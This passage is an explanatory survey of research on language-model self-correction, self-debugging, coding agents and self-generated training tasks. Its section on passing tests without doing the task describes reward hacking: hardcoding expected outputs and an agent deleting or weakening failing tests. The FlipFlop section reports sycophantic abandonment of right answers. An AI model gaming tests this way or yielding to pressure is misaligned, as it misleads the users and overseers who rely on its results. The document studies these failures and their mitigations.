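After one round of debate, which uses six responses, accuracy was 83.2%, while a vote among six samples reached 85.3%. After a second round, which brought the total to nine responses, debate scored 83.0%, while a vote among nine samples reached 88.2%. Huang and colleagues conclude that debate is a way of finding the most common answer, with a model counting the votes less accurately than a program would.

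They did not run the same comparison for a single model that revises its own answer. Self-revision would probably have done worse, since in their tests one round of it, which brought the total to three calls, did not beat a single ordinary answer.

### The case for neutral prompts

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, attribute much of the decline to prompts that tell the model to find problems, since this implies that there are some. In their example, GPT-3.5 is asked where one would find a snake in tall grass and correctly answers "field". When told to find problems with its answer, it reasons that snakes also live in forests and switches to "tropical forest". It keeps "field" when the prompt neutrally asks it to verify the answer.

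Liu and colleagues also set the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most probable next token. They noticed that GPT-3.5 tended to give its verdict on the first answer before any reasons. At higher temperatures, sampling is more random, so a single less probable token can change the verdict, and the model then gives reasons to support it. GPT-4 usually reasoned first and was much less sensitive to temperature.

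Under these conditions, correction raised the average accuracy of four models on six benchmarks by 0.6 to 1.1 points. With Huang and colleagues' wording, three of the four models lost 6 to 12 points. Neutral prompts therefore seem to prevent most of the damage, but the benefit is small. GPT-3.5 rose from 75.92% to 76.00% on CommonsenseQA, a difference of one question out of 1,221. Huang and colleagues had also tried fairly neutral wording at temperature zero. With it, GPT-4-Turbo lost half a point on each of two benchmarks after two rounds, but Llama-2 still lost about 20 points.

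The Qwen2.5 models gained more. The 14-billion-parameter model improved from 74.5% to 88.6% on GSM8K. However, its first answers were worse than those of the 3-billion-parameter model, which scored 85.2%, and even the biased prompts raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score to 86.2%. The second pass may have fixed something other than reasoning, such as the format of the answer.

Some of the small gains may come simply from the extra reasoning in the second pass, whether or not the model detects any error. GPT-3.5 scored 75.35% on CommonsenseQA when it answered without writing out its reasoning. Adding a correction step that reasoned before judging raised this to 75.92%, the same score it got when asked for its reasoning in the first place. Liu and colleagues accept this similarity and describe self-correction as comparable to other ways of prompting a model to reason.

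### Abandoning right answers, and missing wrong ones

People who use chatbots often question an answer without knowing whether it is right. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, imitated this with their FlipFlop experiment. They had ten models answer questions from seven classification tasks, then responded to each answer with one of five challenges. They challenged right and wrong answers alike, so a challenge gave the model no information about whether its answer was right.

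When challenged, the models changed 46% of their answers on average and lost 17 points of accuracy. "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy by 8.1 points, and "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 22.9. Claiming that a teacher had called the answer wrong had about as large an effect as the second challenge. Laban and colleagues interpret this as sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when that makes its answers less accurate. Fine-tuning one model on synthetic conversations of this kind reduced the loss by 60%.

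All ten models were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and only 10.4% of its right ones. But about 88% of its original answers were right, so it would have lost accuracy even if every changed wrong answer had become right. Revision can therefore lower accuracy even when a model changes wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones.

The opposite failure is to leave an obvious error standing. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own partly written answer, and let the model continue. Told by the user that 1 + 1 is 3, a model objects and gives the right sum. When its own answer already contains the 3, it may simply stop there. Tsui measures this blind spot as

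$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's own answer}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}$$

A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 40% of its own would have a blind spot of 50%. The average blind spot for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. These models could often fix the error when it came from the user, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the gap.

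Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples used in supervised fine-tuning, which show finished answers and rarely show a writer stopping to correct a mistake. Most contain no words such as "wait" or "hold on". Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of errors followed by corrections reduced the blind spot by 76.0%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3% without any training.

These figures have two limitations. Every problem in the benchmark contains an error, so the test measures how many wrong answers "Wait" corrects but not how many right answers it would make wrong. The errors were also planted, and many are mistakes the model would not have made itself. Tsui repeated the test with errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected. When these errors appeared in the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have missed the rest because they lacked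 the knowledge to recognize them, which moving an error to the user's message can't fix.

### Training a model to correct itself

If prompting adds little, training might teach a model when to change its answer. Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind first used supervised fine-tuning to train Gemini on its own successful corrections, and found two problems. The model got better at correcting the fixed set of old mistakes it was trained on, but not the new mistakes it made after training. It also tended to leave its first answer unchanged, which scores just as well on the training problems if that answer is good.

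Their method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning on fresh attempts in two stages. The first stage rewards a correct second attempt while a penalty holds the first attempt close to the original model's. Because the model can't collect the reward by improving its first answer, it has to learn to use the second one. The next stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress to the second reward:

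$$b = \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and $\alpha$ is a positive number, ideally above 1. With $\alpha = 2$, the second attempt gets a reward of 3 if it corrects a wrong answer, 1 if it keeps a right answer, and −2 if it changes a right answer to a wrong one.

After this training, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 60.0% of the 500 mathematics problems at the first attempt and 64.4% at the second. It corrected 29 wrong answers and made 7 correct answers wrong. Kumar and colleagues report a 15.6-point improvement in self-correction because they compare this 4.4-point gain with the original model's 11.2-point loss between attempts. That loss was partly due to a prompt suggesting that there might be an error. With Self-Refine's approach, the original model lost only one point. The 4.4-point gain is therefore the more useful figure. Without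 the bonus, the gain was 2.6 points.

On HumanEval, the programming benchmark used for Codex, a Gemini 1.0 Pro model trained the same way improved from 52.4% to 64.6% between attempts without seeing any test results. On the mathematics problems, SCoRe also improved on plain majority voting. With 32 solutions per problem, a majority vote gained 7.4 points, while a vote in which half of the solutions were corrections gained 10.5.

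SCoRe's self-correction is intrinsic when people use the model, since the model gets no outside signal of whether its first answer was right. During training, the model wrote all the attempts, but Kumar and colleagues scored every one with answer keys and unit tests, so it learned when to change an answer from a verifiable reward. They trained only one round of correction, which leaves open whether further rounds would help.

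### Checks inside a reasoning model's answer

Reasoning models write out their working at length before the final answer, often checking a result or going back to try another approach. Developers typically train them by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A reward for the final answer reinforces all the text that led to a right answer, including any checks, whether or not they contributed, while SCoRe's bonus specifically rewards corrections. Other models learn through distillation to check their work and try other approaches.

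Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how often reasoning models change an answer when they check their own work. They collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight models, four trained with reinforcement learning and four by distillation. A language model marked each point where a solution reached a possible final answer, and the researchers compared each answer with the next. More than 90% of the checks between answers confirmed the existing answer, whether it was right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% of the checks corrected a wrong answer.

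The text that the models generated after their first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. This is still better than the 2023 models, which did not improve overall when asked to correct their reasoning. But the models misdirected their effort, checking more after answering easy problems than hard ones.

These figures leave out any error that a model detects before it reaches its first answer, because backtracking before that point counts as part of the first try. Some of the most useful backtracking may happen at that stage. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may check more effectively.

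Kang and colleagues then asked why training on text full of checks helps. They cut solutions off after each possible answer, from the first to the sixth, and fine-tuned two ordinary models on each version, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Training on the longest version rather than the shortest raised accuracy by about 4 points, with 3.75 points coming from better first answers and only 0.3 from later corrections. The checks seem to have helped as extra worked reasoning while teaching the models little about correcting mistakes.

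Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, came to a similar view after sorting 277,534 reasoning steps into 17 types, mostly with an automatic labeller. The models' checks after an answer usually covered the result, but not what might have caused an error or whether another strategy would work better. Explicitly prompting for this deeper reflection fixed 43 of 62 answers that the models' own checks had failed to correct. However, the researchers had chosen those 62 because they were wrong. A model working alone would have to identify its wrong answers itself, and the experiment doesn't show how many right answers the same prompt would have spoiled.

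## Debugging one's own code

A model that revises its own reasoning usually can't find out whether its first answer was right. With code, it can run the program and use execution feedback, such as outputs, error messages and test results. This feedback comes from outside the model, so using it goes beyond intrinsic self-correction. But running a program only shows what the program does, and a person or the model still has to specify what it should do. How useful the feedback is depends heavily on which of them writes that specification.

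### Self-Debugging

*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) used a few worked examples to prompt models to debug their own programs, without changing their weights. Each full turn of debugging has three steps.

1. The model writes a program.
2. The model explains the program line by line. Where possible, a computer also runs it, and the model sees the result.
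3. The model or a set of unit tests gives a verdict on whether the program is correct. If the verdict is negative, the model writes a new version and the next turn begins.

The process ends with a positive verdict or after ten turns, though most successful runs took no more than three. The researchers compare the explanation step to rubber duck debugging, in which a programmer finds a bug by explaining the code to a rubber duck.

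Their worked example uses SQL, a language for querying databases. The database lists customers and their orders, and each order has one status. The task is to find the names of customers who have both "On Road" and "Shipped" orders. The first query selects customers with an order that is "On Road" or "Shipped". The model runs it, explains it clause by clause, and concludes that it returns customers with either status. The task requires both, so the model judges the query wrong and replaces OR with AND.

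This version fails too, because the database checks the condition on one order at a time and no order has two statuses. The query returns an empty table, and the model generates an explanation that the two conditions exclude each other. The third query, which the model accepts, builds a separate list of customers for each status and keeps the names that appear on both.

The model found the mistake in the first query without the help of a test, by describing the query in words and comparing the description with the question. Running the query was more useful in the second round, when it returned an empty table. This suggested a mistake but didn't prove one, since a shop might really have no such customers.

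### Four kinds of feedback

With the simplest feedback, the model learns only whether its program is correct. Unit-test feedback adds the failed tests and their results. With explanation feedback, the model also describes its code line by line. With trace feedback, it writes out its prediction of what each step of a run would do, without ever seeing the program's actual intermediate values.

Chen, Lin and colleagues compared these on two benchmarks that include unit tests. TransCoder has 560 functions to translate from C++ to Python, and the model is given all ten unit tests for each. MBPP has 500 short Python problems with three unit tests each, and the model is given one of them. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

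| Model and benchmark | First program | Verdict using tests | Test results shown | Model's own verdict | Own verdict with imagined trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, TransCoder | 80.4 | 89.3 | 91.6 | 83.4 | 83.9 |
| GPT-3.5, TransCoder | 89.1 | 91.6 | 92.7 | 89.1 | 89.1 |
| GPT-4, TransCoder | 77.3 | 80.9 | 88.8 | 78.2 | 78.4 |
| Codex, MBPP | 61.4 | 68.2 | 69.4 | 57.6 | 66.2 |
| GPT-3.5, MBPP | 67.6 | 70.8 | 72.2 | 68.2 | 69.2 |
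| GPT-4, MBPP | 72.8 | 78.8 | 80.6 | 76.0 | 76.4 |

Most of Codex's improvement on TransCoder came from learning only that a program had failed. The same feedback raised GPT-4's score by 3.6 percentage points, and seeing the test results added another 7.9. Adding an explanation to the test results raised Codex to 92.5% and GPT-4 to 90.4%.

Debugging can't lower the score on TransCoder, because it begins only when a program fails one of the tests used for scoring. Using the answer key had the same effect in the previous section's reasoning experiments, but using the tests is easier to justify, because anyone translating a C++ function can run the original to get the expected outputs.

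In "Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug", GPT-3.5 stayed at 89.1% accuracy on TransCoder when it couldn't run its code, whatever form of feedback it wrote. The paper reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to be overconfident in their first programs. On the 500 MBPP problems, Codex solved 19 fewer after debugging when it judged only whether its code was correct, but 24 more when it first predicted step by step how the code would run.

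An imagined trace contains no outside information, so Codex must have improved by using knowledge it already had but hadn't applied when it gave a verdict without a trace. This is the best evidence in the paper that a model can debug without outside information. Codex still solved fewer problems this way (66.2%) than when a single human-written test helped decide the verdict (68.2%). An imagined trace can also mislead the model. On TransCoder, adding one to the real test results lowered Codex's score from 91.6% to 87.9%.

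On Spider, the SQL benchmark, the models could run their queries but had no tests. Explaining its queries raised Codex's accuracy from 81.3% to 84.1%, with a gain of nine points on the hardest questions. The other three models gained about a point or less, so the worked example shows the method's most favorable case.

On TransCoder and MBPP, 60% to 70% of successful repairs were small changes that corrected the output of a nearly correct program. Over 30% of those on TransCoder dealt with differences between C++ and Python. For example, dividing two integers gives an integer in C++ but can give a fraction in Python, and a model may not account for this until it receives a wrong output.

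### Repair compared with fresh samples

When tests are available, the model can also use its extra calls to write new programs from scratch. The tests then pick out one that works, which makes them the oracle that pass@k assumes. Suppose that a fresh program solves a given problem with probability $p$, and that a repair of a failed program succeeds with probability $q$. The chances of success with two programs are

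$$\text{two fresh programs: } p + (1-p)\,p \qquad \text{one program and one repair: } p + (1-p)\,q$$

so repair is worthwhile only if $q$ is greater than $p$. If $p$ is 0.3, a second fresh program already raises the chance of success from 30% to 51%. A study that compares repaired programs only with the failed originals gives debugging the credit for those 21 points.

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared self-repair with a baseline of only fresh programs, using the same total number of programs for both and counting repaired programs as well as originals. On APPS, a set of interview and competition problems, GPT-4 wrote ten programs per problem and repaired each failure once. It solved 1.05 times as many problems as it did with 20 fresh programs. When it wrote two programs and repaired each up to ten times, it solved 0.97 times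 as many as the baseline.

With the best settings, GPT-4 beat the baseline by 8% on APPS, while GPT-3.5 improved only slightly. On HumanEval, the smaller Code Llama improved by up to 10% and GPT-3.5 by up to 3%. The trends were similar when the researchers counted tokens, including those used to write feedback.

Repair worked better with more initial programs, probably because at least one was then likely to be close to a solution. It was hard to predict when repair would beat fresh sampling. Stronger models were better at repairing programs for easier problems, but new programs were also more likely to solve those problems, so $p$ and $q$ tended to rise together.

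Chen, Lin and colleagues had reported a comparison more favourable to debugging, in which debugging a single SQL query matched a baseline that sampled 16. But that baseline had no tests and chose the query whose result was most common among the samples, so it could discard a correct one. Resampling is a much stronger competitor to debugging when it can use tests to choose among the samples.

### Who explains the failure

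Olausson and colleagues suspected that models could fix bugs better than they could diagnose them, so they had a weaker model write and repair programs while a stronger one explained the failures. With explanations from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 solved more APPS problems at every budget than it did with its own explanations or with fresh samples. Code Llama also improved when a stronger model explained its failures. These gains aren't self-improvement, since the explanations come from another model. The budget also counts only programs, not the higher price of the stronger model.

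In one experiment, 16 people explained why 40 programs written by GPT-4 had failed, with two explanations for each program. GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs from each explanation. Its repairs passed the tests 33.3% of the time using its own explanations and 52.6% using the human ones. On competition problems, the human explanations raised the rate from 3.7% to 14.7%.

Only two of the participants' 80 explanations contained blocks of code, so they had not simply handed over the solution. On a quick reading, 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations were clearly inaccurate, compared with seven of the human ones. Seven of the human explanations also admitted uncertainty, while none of GPT-4's did. GPT-4 had the error messages but misread them, so its difficulty here was not a lack of execution feedback. The models date from 2023, and later ones may diagnose their bugs better.

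### Tests the model writes itself

Many programming tasks come without tests, but the model can write its own. Inputs are fairly easy to write. Expected outputs are harder, because the model has to solve the problem for each input, and it relies on the same understanding of the task that it used to write the program.

Suppose a user wants the second-largest distinct number in a list, but the model misreads this as the second item after sorting from largest to smallest. For the list 5, 5, 3, its program will return 5 instead of 3. The model will also put 5 in its test as the expected output, so the program will pass. Running the code can't reveal the error, because the program and the test share the misreading.

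*Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) had four models write ten tests per problem and checked the expected outputs against reference solutions. GPT-4o got about 90% of the outputs right on HumanEval, but its whole set of tests was correct for only 59% of the problems. No other model did better. If the errors were independent, all ten tests would be correct only about a third of the time, so the errors must cluster on certain problems. One would expect this if the model misunderstands some tasks entirely, though the outputs for some problems may just be hard to work out by hand.

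Models often scored lower after debugging their code with tests they had written themselves. Claude 3.5 Sonnet started at 94.5% on HumanEval. After two rounds of detailed feedback, it reached 97.6% with the benchmark's tests but fell to 87.2% with its own. GPT-4o started at 92.1%, rose to 95.1% with the benchmark's tests and fell to 91.5% with its own.

The problem arises partly because a model that already solves more than nine problems in ten writes few incorrect programs, so when a test fails, the test itself is often wrong. On HumanEval and MBPP, most of the programs that failed self-written tests were correct. On LiveCodeBench, a set of harder competition problems, more of the failures came from real bugs. There, GPT-4o improved from 46.0% to 49.1% after two rounds of being told only whether its code passed its own tests, although Claude still lost 6.5 points when it was shown the details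 of the test results.

Detailed feedback usually helped when the tests were correct. When the model wrote its own tests, detailed feedback tended to do more harm than a pass-or-fail result, because the model could revise its code to match a wrong expected output.

Chen, Tao and colleagues also tried leaving out the expected outputs. They ran the program on the model's own test inputs, recorded the values of its variables at each stage, and showed the model these values without telling it whether the program had passed. After one round, all four models improved on LiveCodeBench, by 0.4 to 1.3 points. Results on the easier benchmarks were mixed. This method relies on the model's test inputs, which were valid more than 90% of the time, and not on its expected outputs, which were less reliable. It also shows the model the actual values of the variables, which the model might get wrong if it had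 to imagine the trace.

### How much coding agents gain from running code

A coding agent is a model that uses tools in a loop to read files, edit them and run commands. On SWE-bench, agents repair reported bugs in real Python projects, and each repair is scored with the benchmark's own tests. *To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents on the public SWE-bench leaderboard ran tests an average of 8.8 times per task.

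Lin and colleagues tested how much running code helps by giving agents 200 SWE-bench tasks with and without code execution. Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 131 tasks when it could run code freely and 127 when told not to. OpenAI's Codex agent, which uses GPT-5.2 and shares only its name with the older model, solved 148 with execution and 147 without. None of the differences was statistically significant. Claude Code used 56% to 62% fewer tokens without execution.

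Claude Code sometimes ignored the instruction, so the researchers repeated half of its tasks with the test commands blocked. It solved 63 of them, compared with 67 when it could run code freely. The samples are too small to rule out a benefit of a few points from running code.

These agents often got the repair right without help, and more than half of their runs involved only one edit. On tasks they failed with or without execution, the tests they ran often missed the problem. When Claude Code ran tests after editing on these tasks, at least one test run passed in 81% of cases, compared with 100% for Codex. Those test runs could include the project's existing tests as well as new ones. Some of the rejected repairs may also have been correct if the official test was too narrow.

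Memorization is another possible explanation. The bugs and their fixes are public, and a model that has memorized a fix has less need to test it. Only 24% of Claude Code's repairs and 1% of Codex's were identical in the two conditions, which is evidence against word-for-word recall, but a model could still benefit from having seen the project before.

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines the tests that agents write. Across 500 SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% and wrote new test files for 2.4%, while Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% and wrote them for 97.6%. The models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also changed the prompts.

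When GPT-5.2 was asked to write tests, it did so on nearly every task and solved 359 tasks, as many as before. It solved 27 tasks it had previously failed and failed 27 it had previously solved. When Kimi was told not to write tests, it used about half as many input tokens and solved 13 fewer tasks. The difference in tasks solved wasn't statistically significant, but the plausible range runs from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. The agents could still run existing tests in both conditions, so the experiment measures the value of new test files, not of testing in general.

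The agents often used these files to see what the program did, much as the models did when they saw the values of their variables. Many of the files were therefore not tests in the strict sense. On the tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about four statements that print a value for every one that checks a value.

The gains in the 2023 experiments were larger partly because those models had tests that people had written for the exact task. A coding agent has to choose or write tests that capture the bug, and if it has misunderstood the bug, its tests may miss it. The agents in these studies used models from 2025 or earlier and only repaired bugs in Python. Lin and colleagues think execution may matter more for work such as making programs faster, where an agent has to measure the result.

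### Training a model to debug

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to use execution feedback. In *RLEF* (2024), the model makes several attempts at a competition problem, using error messages and test results to guide each revision. The reward is verifiable because it depends only on whether the final program passes held-out tests.

*MURPHY* (2025) builds on GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares each answer with others to the same prompt. When a program fails its tests, the model gets it back with feedback and writes several new attempts, repeating this until one passes or it reaches the turn limit. Training can therefore reward revisions as well as first attempts.

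*Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) takes a related approach, training the model to predict what its program will output. The model writes a program, predicts its output for each public test, and uses the predictions to decide whether to submit the program or fix it. Early predictions may be too poor to be useful, so training starts with feedback from real runs. This is a trained version of the imagined trace. The model's predictions replace running the code, but the expected outputs still come from the tests.

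Mishra, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Let Execution Do the Teaching*, turned compiler errors and failing tests into repair exercises for an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash. On 26 C++ tasks, their best version solved 45.2% in the first round of tests and 61.5% within two rounds. A second attempt from scratch would probably have produced some of that 16-point gain. With so few tasks, each one accounts for almost four percentage points.

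### Passing the tests without doing the task

Training that rewards passing tests can favour programs that pass without solving the problem, which is a form of reward hacking. If the model is given the expected outputs, it can copy them into the program. For example, one TransCoder test requires `caesar_cipher('11', 93)` to return `'tt'`. A program that looked up this answer and the other nine would get full marks, because the model is given all ten tests and the score depends only on them.

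Held-out tests, which RLEF and MBPP both use, make it harder for a model to pass without solving the problem. A coding agent that can edit files could also delete or weaken a failing test. SWE-bench limits the effect of this by applying the agent's repair to a clean copy of the project and running the benchmark's own tests there. A model rewarded for passing tests it wrote itself could raise its reward by writing easier ones.

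A genuine attempt to fix a bug can be wrong and still pass a weak test, and the pass rate alone can't distinguish it from a program written only to pass. The failed repairs in the study by Lin and colleagues are therefore not evidence of gaming.

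## Models that write their own tasks

In the debugging experiments, models sometimes wrote their own tests, but people wrote the problems. A model can also write the problems, as in Constitutional AI, where a model generated most of the red-team prompts. In this section's methods, a model writes nearly all of its training tasks. The methods differ in where the answers come from and what checks them.

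### Self-Instruct

OpenAI had hired people to write the examples that taught InstructGPT to follow instructions. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, had GPT-3 write such examples for itself. Each task consists of an instruction in plain language and at least one instance, which is an output together with any input the task needs. The seed data were 175 tasks with one instance each, written by the researchers and their labmates. From there the procedure runs in a loop:

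1. A program draws eight instructions from the pool of tasks, six written by people and two by the model, and shows them to GPT-3, which writes new ones.
2. GPT-3 decides whether each new instruction is a classification task, meaning that the answer is one of a small set of labels. The prompt for this step contains 31 seed instructions as examples.
3. GPT-3 writes the instances. For most tasks it writes the input first and then the output. For classification tasks it writes the label first and then an input that fits it.
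4. A program filters the results and adds the surviving tasks to the pool.

The reversed order in step 3 counters a bias toward one label. When GPT-3 wrote inputs first for a task about detecting grammatical errors, it usually wrote correct sentences, so almost every example would have had the same label.

In step 4, a new instruction enters the pool only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every existing instruction is below 0.7. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. If that series has $L$ words and the texts have $m$ and $n$ words, the similarity is

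$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

"Write a poem about the sea" and "Write a short poem about the sea" share six words in order, which gives a score of 12/13, or 0.92, so the filter rejects the second. "Compose verses on the ocean" asks for much the same thing as the first, but shares only "the" with it and scores 0.18, so the filter accepts it. Because the filter compares only wording, it can't detect a task repeated in different words. Other rules remove instructions that mention images or graphs, instructions of unusual length, and instances that give different outputs for the same input.

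The loop produced 52,445 instructions, about 300 for every seed task, and 82,439 instances. One of the researchers checked a random sample of 200. The instruction described a valid task in 92% and the input suited the task in 79%, but the output was correct and acceptable in only 58%. All three parts were valid in 54%.

### Why training on faulty examples worked

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the original GPT-3 on this data and tested it on Super-NaturalInstructions, a benchmark with 119 tasks that were not in the training data. Fine-tuning raised the model's score from 6.8 to 39.9. An early version of InstructGPT, which OpenAI had fine-tuned on human demonstrations, scored 40.8.

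A model can gain that much from data that is wrong almost half the time because a lot of what it learns is the form of an answer. The original GPT-3 usually responded to an instruction with irrelevant or repetitive text and failed to stop at the right point. The benchmark scores answers by their ROUGE-L overlap with a reference answer, so extra text can lower the score sharply. If the reference is the single word "positive" and the model writes "positive" followed by 19 other words, it scores 2/21, or just under 0.1, whereas it would score 1 if it stopped after the first word. An example with a wrong label still teaches the model to give a label and stop. Wang and colleagues also found that most of the faulty examples had the right format or were partly correct.

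The results for different amounts of data fit this explanation. On Super-NaturalInstructions, the gains levelled off after a few hundred instructions. That is very little data for learning the knowledge needed for 119 varied tasks, so GPT-3 probably had most of it already.

But the content of the answers also mattered. The researchers wrote 252 more practical instructions, on subjects such as email and programming, and rated the models' answers themselves. The model kept improving on these until it had been trained on about 16,000 instructions. More data made almost no difference after that, but better answers still helped. When the researchers had InstructGPT-003, a stronger model, rewrite all the outputs for the same tasks, GPT-3 did 10% better after training on the rewritten data.

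Human-written data was also still more effective than Self-Instruct data when it resembled the test. GPT-3 scored 49.5 after training on tasks from the benchmark's own training set, almost ten points more than after training on Self-Instruct data alone. Using both raised the score to 51.6.

Wang and colleagues expected most of the improvement to be on tasks common in pretraining text. GPT-3 can only generate tasks to which it assigns a high probability, and its answers are least reliable on unusual ones. They also worried that the loop could amplify social biases, because the model generates new text from its own earlier text.

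### Alpaca and distillation

Wang and colleagues point out that rewriting the outputs with InstructGPT-003 was distillation. Alpaca, a 2023 model from Stanford, applied the Self-Instruct idea entirely through distillation. A stronger OpenAI model generated the training data, and Meta's LLaMA was trained on it. The procedure for writing tasks can be almost identical in the two cases, but in Self-Instruct the same model generates the data and is trained on it, while Alpaca's improvement could come from any knowledge the OpenAI model had and LLaMA lacked.

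Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, measured how much the teacher model matters. They fine-tuned the same student model, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, on different datasets and fitted a line relating its win rate against a reference model to the logarithm of the number of training examples. The slope was 1.99 for Alpaca's data, which they list as distilled from ChatGPT, and 5.40 for a version of Alpaca with answers from GPT-4.

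### Instruction backtranslation

Li and colleagues wanted good answers without using a stronger model, so they took human writing from the web. Plenty of it would make a good answer to some request that nobody has written down. Their method, instruction backtranslation, has the model write that request. The name comes from machine translation, where a model translates human text into another language to create training pairs.

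The researchers began with 3,200 human-written instructions and answers, and 502,000 passages of English web text. They fine-tuned LLaMA on the human examples in reverse, so that it learned to predict an instruction from an answer. This model wrote an instruction for every passage. A second copy of LLaMA, fine-tuned on the same examples in the normal direction, then rated each pair on a five-point scale. The researchers trained the model on the best pairs and had the improved model rate the pairs again. After the second round they kept 41,821 pairs, about 8% of the total.

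The selection was essential. Training on unselected pairs didn't improve the model, however many there were, while performance rose steadily with more selected pairs. In Self-Instruct, by contrast, even faulty data was useful, plausibly because GPT-3's mistakes mostly still had the form of an answer, whereas a passage from a web page may be accurate but not read like a reply.

The largest LLaMA model trained this way won 83.7% of comparisons with InstructGPT-003, as judged by GPT-4. LLaMA models of the same size won 71.8% after training on 9,000 human examples and 62.7% after training on 1,000 carefully chosen ones. Human raters' preferences were broadly similar to GPT-4's. The model wrote questions and selected pairs, but it learned its answers from people, most of whom had written them for some other purpose.

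### Absolute Zero

Self-Instruct doesn't check whether an answer is right, and it writes tasks without regard to what the model already does well. Self-play addresses the second problem by adapting tasks to the solver's performance. In games such as Go, a program can improve by playing against itself because the rules determine who won. With language models, the two sides usually have different roles. A proposer sets problems, a solver attempts them, and the proposer's reward depends on the solver's success rate.

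Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained one model in both roles and checked the answers with a Python executor, a program that runs code. Each problem has three parts: a program $p$, an input $i$, and the output $o$ that the program returns for $i$. The solver sees some of the parts and has to supply the rest.

Suppose the program sorts a list and removes duplicates, the input is [3, 1, 3], and the output is [1, 3]. The three kinds of task are then:

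- **Deduction.** The solver gets the program and the input and predicts the output, [1, 3].
- **Abduction.** The solver gets the program and the output and looks for an input that would produce it. The executor runs the program on the solver's proposal, so [3, 1, 1] is as good an answer as the original.
- **Induction.** The solver gets some inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes the program. The executor also tests the program on pairs that the solver hasn't seen, so it can't succeed by memorizing the examples.

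For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes a program and an input, given earlier tasks and an instruction to produce something different. The executor computes the output, so the answer is right even if the proposer would have predicted a different output. The executor also rejects programs that crash, return nothing or use certain risky packages, and it runs each program twice to exclude those whose output varies. For induction, the proposer takes an existing program and writes new inputs and a description of the program, but nothing checks whether the description is accurate.

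### The proposer's reward

A problem teaches the solver little if it always succeeds or always fails. Zhao and colleagues therefore let the solver attempt each problem several times and calculate its success rate $\bar r$. The proposer's reward is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With eight attempts, a problem solved twice earns the proposer 0.75 and one solved seven times earns it 0.125. A problem solved every time or never earns nothing. (The full reward also penalizes badly formatted responses.)

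The paper describes this as favouring moderate difficulty, but the highest reward, 0.875, goes to a problem solved once in eight attempts. The description is right on average, because very hard problems often end with no successes at all. If the solver's true chance of success is $q$ and it makes $n$ attempts, the expected reward works out as

$$1 - q - (1-q)^n$$

With eight attempts, the proposer's expected reward is 0.10 when the solver's success rate $q$ is 90%, 0.50 when it is 50%, 0.65 when it is 25%, and 0.29 when it is 5%. The proposer earns most from problems that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time. As the solver improves, such a problem earns less, so the proposer has to find harder ones.

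### What Absolute Zero achieved

Zhao and colleagues trained two versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the ordinary model and one with extra pretraining on code. They tested both on standard coding and mathematics benchmarks. The table compares them with models that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning on problems people collected.

| Starting model and training | Human-curated problems | Coding | Mathematics | Average |
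|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no further training | None | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Ordinary, Absolute Zero | None | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Ordinary, Open-Reasoner-Zero | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Coder, no further training | None | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Coder, Absolute Zero | None | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Coder, AceCoder | 22,000 | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |

The large improvement in mathematics is striking because the model trained only on problems about code. In the paper's headline result, the coder version beat Open-Reasoner-Zero, the best earlier model of this size, by 1.8 points, but Open-Reasoner-Zero started from the ordinary model. When Absolute Zero also started from the ordinary model, it finished 1.8 points behind. Its lead was only half a point over another model that started there and trained on 8,500 human-curated problems. These results suggest that self-set problems were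 about as useful as a modest collection of human ones, and less useful than a large one.

Larger coder models gained more. Those with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improved by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, respectively. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 improved by 3.2 points.

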